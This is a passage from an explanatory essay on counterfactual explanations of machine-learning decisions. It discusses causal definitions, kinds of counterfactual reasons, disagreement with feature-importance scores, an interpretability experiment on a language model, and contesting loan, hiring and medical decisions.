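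But Woodward and Hitchcock ask for more than a single counterfactual. For the linear bank, "a debt of 2 would have been enough" describes only one point of the full dependence, which is that income minus twice the debt must be at least 20. Philosophers also disagree about whether counterfactual explanations identify difference makers, the facts that actually made a difference to the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites Taylor, who argues that explanations of algorithms can miss difference makers, and Baron, who argues that counterfactual explanations can capture them under certain conditions. Ben's approval is a difficult case for Baron's view.

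### When several facts are each enough

Ben has a sufficient income, low debts and a guarantor. His guarantor alone is enough for approval, and so are his income and low debts together. Lawyers often test whether a fact caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened *but for* that fact. By this test, no single fact about Ben caused his approval, because the bank would still have approved him if any one of the three had been missing.

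The same thing happens when lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) uses this example to introduce a definition of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The definition counts both the lightning and the match as causes because it applies the but-for test in altered circumstances. If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, and vice versa.

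Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a stricter version. We may hold other facts as they actually were while we change the supposed cause, but we may not change them. The definitions give different results for Ben:

| Definition | Causes of Ben's approval |
|---|---|
| But-for test | no single fact |
| Halpern and Pearl's versions of 2001 and 2005 | his guarantor; his income; his low debts |
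| Halpern's version of 2015 | his guarantor and income together; his guarantor and low debts together |

Under the earlier versions, Ben's income is a cause because the decision would have depended on it if he'd had no guarantor. The causes in the last row are the same as Ben's CXps. Causes and CXps match in this way for any classifier if we look only at its inputs and its decision and can set each feature independently. Features that we don't change keep their actual values, so being allowed to hold them fixed makes no difference. The remaining conditions are that changing the set can alter the decision and that changing a smaller part of it can't, which is the definition of a CXp. So counterfactual explanations do state causes in a respectable sense, even when no single change is enough to alter the decision.

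One CXp still leaves out a lot. Ben can't tell from "Ben would have lost the loan without his guarantor and his income" that the guarantor alone was enough, or that his low debts could have helped. The complete list of CXps contains this information because it determines the AXps, but few programs return the whole list.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, suggest another way to express it. They say a decision happened "because" of some facts only if those facts are its only AXp. Ben's approval has two AXps, so no "because" statement is true of it. But they also define statements of the form "even if ..., because ...". The bank would have approved Ben *even if* he had had no guarantor, *because* his income is sufficient and his debts are low. It would also have approved him *even if* his income had been too low, *because* he has a guarantor. These statements are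 counterfactuals too, but unlike ordinary counterfactual explanations, they describe changes that leave the decision the same.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper studied what counterfactual explanations leave out by listing nine properties, or axioms, that someone might want a program's explanations to have. In their framework, an explanation is a set of feature values, which may include values the instance would need to lose or gain.

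| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every instance gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the instance has. |
| Coreness | It contains only values that all instances with this decision have. |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly these values changes the decision, whatever the new values are. |
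| Novelty | It contains no value that the instance has. |
| Strong Validity | Every instance with these values gets a different decision. |
| Weak Validity | Putting these values into the instance changes the decision. |

No program can satisfy all nine. Some conflicts are obvious: an explanation that satisfies both Feasibility and Novelty has to be empty. Others are less so. Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations are impossible, and one of them is Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. Their example is a classifier that recommends where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favorite activity:

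| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the classifier recommends the cinema. Feasibility allows an explanation to mention only "freezing", "reading" or both. Sceptical Validity rules out each of these:

- "Freezing" fails because a mild day with a friend who reads also leads to the cinema.
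- "Reading" fails because a freezing day with a friend who climbs also leads to the cinema.
- "Freezing and reading" fails because a mild day with a friend who skis also leads to the cinema.

An empty explanation also fails because it changes nothing, so there is no explanation to give and Success is violated. This conflict can't arise for Ana's bank, where every feature is yes-or-no, so losing one value means gaining the other.

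The remaining possible combinations lead to five kinds of counterfactual. A *necessary reason* is a set of values whose loss would change the decision, and a *sufficient reason* is a set whose presence would change it. Global reasons concern every instance with the same decision, and local reasons concern one instance. The table applies all five kinds to three days, listing only single-value explanations.

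| Kind | What the values do | Hot, climbing: beach | Mild, climbing: mountain | Freezing, reading: cinema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | no instance gets this decision without them | hot | none | none |
| Local necessary | replacing them with anything else changes this decision | hot | mild; climbing | none |
| Global sufficient | no instance with them gets this decision | mild; freezing | hot; reading | hot |
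| Sceptical sufficient | same, but all of them are new to this instance | mild; freezing | hot; reading | hot |
| Credulous sufficient | they are new and change the decision in this instance | mild; freezing | hot; freezing; reading; skiing | hot; skiing |

The global and sceptical sufficient reasons differ only for longer explanations. "Freezing and skiing" never leads to the cinema, so it is a global reason against the cinema. It isn't a sceptical reason on the freezing day, because "freezing" is not new.

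Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing programs return credulous sufficient reasons, including those that minimize a distance, change the fewest features, or compute CXps. They were the first to describe local necessary reasons and both of the stricter kinds of sufficient reason. The last column shows the limitation of the credulous kind. On the freezing day, a taste for skiing would have changed the recommendation from the cinema to the mountain. The model still recommends the cinema to skiers on a mild day, so this explanation could mislead someone into thinking it never does.

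One advantage of credulous reasons is that at least one always exists if all features may change. A complete list of them also loses no information. Putting each one into the instance gives an input with a different decision, so the list shows exactly which inputs get the same decision and which don't. With only two classes, this determines the classifier's decision on every input. The gaps in a counterfactual explanation therefore come from reporting only one or a few of these reasons. Amgoud and Cooper think that people would often prefer necessary reasons when they exist, since "it is the beach because it is hot" covers every alternative temperature at once. They base this on research showing that people like short explanations, but did not test it on users.

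### Large weights and small effects

If counterfactuals and importance scores both explained why a model decided, we might expect them to agree. They often don't. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a small example in which the most important feature has no effect at all on the decision. A system looks at three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes the following score and acts if the score is at least 1:

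*A + B + 10AC + 10BC*

With all three features present, the score is 22. Its Shapley values, measured against an instance with none of the features, are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. Yet C never affects the decision, because it raises the score only if A or B is present, and then the score is already at least 1.

We can avoid this by computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, which gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But a system that acts only if A *and* B are present gets the same three values, although removing either one would change its decision. So the scores don't distinguish the two rules, just as they didn't distinguish Ana's two banks.

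Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found large mismatches of this kind on real data, where top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision. They argue that a completely satisfactory explanation would name features that are both, but realistic models seldom have any, so they measured degrees of each. For necessity, they let a program change only one feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. For sufficiency, they let it change every feature except that one and measured how much this restriction lowered its success rate.

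They did this for 200 people in each dataset. On German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest had a necessity above 50%, and many of the values were below 30%. The other 17 features together reached almost 100%, but this comparison favors them because a program with more features to change has more ways to succeed. The sufficiency of each top feature was close to zero. That test is also hard to pass, since one feature out of 20 seldom determines a credit decision, but the results were similarly low when the researchers fixed all three top features at once.

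A third dataset, from the lender LendingClub, was a partial exception. It contains a grade that the company assigns to each loan, and LIME ranked this grade first for 98% of applicants. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce a counterfactual. But the sufficiency of the top feature stayed below 20%, so other changes could usually change the decision without changing the grade.

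The disagreement can affect what an auditor concludes. Mothilal and colleagues also studied a model that uses more than 200 features to predict whether a hospital will admit a patient. They ranked the features by how often DiCE changed them and compared this ranking with those from LIME and SHAP. Triage measurements ranked highest with DiCE, the patient's main complaint with LIME, and demographic features with SHAP. An auditor who used only DiCE could easily report that the model relies mainly on medical measurements, while one who used only SHAP could report that it relies mainly on demographics.

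Importance scores can disagree with counterfactuals without being wrong. Mothilal and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring sufficiency, while counterfactuals measure necessity, so people should use both. Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods compare an instance with different alternatives. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley scores are equivalent to scores based on how often each feature changes across the counterfactuals, provided the counterfactuals meet certain conditions. The rankings then agree, but a score for each feature still can't show which features have to change together.

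### Same decisions, different computations

Changes to the input reveal which function a model computes, but not how the model computes it. For example, a bank could store the eight rows of Ana's loan table and look up each applicant, or it could evaluate the rule "income and debts, or a guarantor". The two programs agree on every input, so the same counterfactuals about inputs are true of both, and no number of altered applications would show which program the bank uses.

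Darwiche and Hirth explain a college admissions classifier that uses a Bayesian network, which calculates with probabilities. They first convert it into a diagram of yes-or-no questions that makes the same decision for every applicant, and then compute the reasons from the diagram. These reasons are also correct for the network, because Darwiche and Hirth define a reason by what would guarantee the decision. But the network doesn't reach its decisions by going through the questions one by one.

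Liu and Lorini explicitly accept this limit. They treat a classifier as a causal system with only inputs and an output, and point out that many philosophical disputes about causal explanation then disappear, including whether an explanation has to describe the chain of events that led to the outcome. Galhotra and colleagues quote Lewis as writing that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." A counterfactual about inputs provides such information, but only about where that history began.

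The steps between input and output can determine what caused a decision. Suppose a guarantor-first program approves anyone with a guarantor and checks income and debts only for the rest. An income-first program checks income and debts first and looks for a guarantor only if those don't qualify the applicant. Both programs make the decisions in Ana's table and give Ben the same counterfactual explanations.

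Halpern's 2015 definition nevertheless gives the two programs' approvals of Ben different causes, because it lets us hold intermediate steps as they actually were. In the guarantor-first program, the check of income and debts never ran, so it never approved Ben. If we hold fixed that this check didn't approve him and remove his guarantor, the program rejects him. His guarantor therefore caused the approval on its own, and his income and debts did not contribute. In the income-first program, his income and his low debts are each a cause by themselves, and his guarantor is not. Halpern's own example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered without her throw.

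Ben may not care which check approved him. For someone who wants to contest a decision, the function may be all that matters. Huang and Grote define contestability as having information that can serve as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they don't require this information to describe the model's internal logic. In one of their examples, a company would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. It would also have hired him if he had been white. They argue that Kenji should be able to challenge the decision on the second ground, even though that change isn't minimal and even if race was not the main reason for his rejection.

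An applicant still has to find the relevant counterfactual. The decision may stay the same if the applicant were white, or if the applicant were a man, but change if the applicant were a white man. Someone with five yes-or-no features that the law protects would have to test 31 combinations to rule out discrimination of this kind. Huang and Grote suggest letting people submit a limited number of altered versions of their own applications, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit is a compromise, since unlimited queries could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model.

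Engineers who want to predict what a model will do on untried inputs, or after someone modifies it, have more reason to care about the process. They can still use counterfactuals, but about the model's internal states. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Replacing "Dallas" with a Californian city and getting "Sacramento" would fit either account.

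The researchers instead kept the sentence the same and changed the model's internal activity. They identified patterns of activity that represent Texas, suppressed them, and activated patterns that represent California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the state as an intermediate step. They also found signs of a direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the route through the state. This kind of experiment requires full access to the model and depends on identifying the right patterns. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

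The Dallas experiment fits Woodward and Hitchcock's account as well as any change to a loan application does, because it shows how an answer depends on a variable that someone can change. The lookup table is therefore a problem for explanations that mention only inputs, not for the idea that explanations describe what would have been different.

### True of the model, false of the applicant

A counterfactual concerns a classifier's decision, which is not the same as its prediction. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that refusing credit is different from predicting default. A lender may approve a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. "You would have got the loan with a higher income" can therefore be true because of the lender's profit margin, even if the estimated risk was already acceptable. As with Ana's guarantor, the change that gets someone the loan may not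 affect whether they repay it.

The difference between model and world can be a reason to contest a decision. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation given is that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The pattern is sensible in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual is true of the model, and it shows that the model relied on a pattern that doesn't apply to him. If the model is 95% accurate, he has a reason to think he is among the 5% it gets wrong. However, he can see this only if he knows about iron in vegan diets, anemia and his own condition.

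Sometimes the counterfactual is only one part of the argument. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. A discrimination case on his behalf depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better test results. It also depends on two claims about Behm and the job rather than the program, that his illness lowered his results and that it had little bearing on how well he could do the work.

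Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that some counterfactuals about people may not make sense. Their example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." To evaluate it, we have to imagine a Nora who differs only in race, which they say presupposes a particular theory of race. If races don't exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to vary. If race is a social position that consists partly of ancestry, history and relations of power, we can't change it and keep the rest of Nora's life the same. The assumption that race can be changed on its own fits best with the view that race is a separate biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

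Kasirzadeh and Smart also return to the question of which worlds count as similar, which Stalnaker and Lewis left open. Lewis ranks worlds partly by how far they violate the laws of nature, which gives little guidance about social categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart think that any choice of similar worlds reflects somebody's standpoint, and that the same counterfactual can be true under one choice and false under another. They want designers who use counterfactuals to state what they take race or gender to be, which worlds they treat as similar and why, and what harm these choices could do.

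A defender can reply that a question about a classifier is narrower. If Nora's application has a field for race, anyone with access to the program can change the entry and see whether the decision changes. This doesn't require a theory of race, any more than changing the income field requires a theory of money. If the decision changes, the program used the entry, and Nora has grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote rely on such counterfactuals, but they claim only that one such result can justify reviewing Nora's case, not that it proves discrimination against a whole group.

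This reply seems right for programs that record race, but many don't. Suppose Nora's bank doesn't record race but uses her ZIP code, in a city where most Latino residents live in a few neighborhoods. If Nora were not Latina but lived at the same address, the bank would still reject her. But she would probably have grown up and bought a home elsewhere if she were not Latina, and the bank might then approve her. The program can calculate the decision for either version of Nora, but nothing in it determines which version the question is about.
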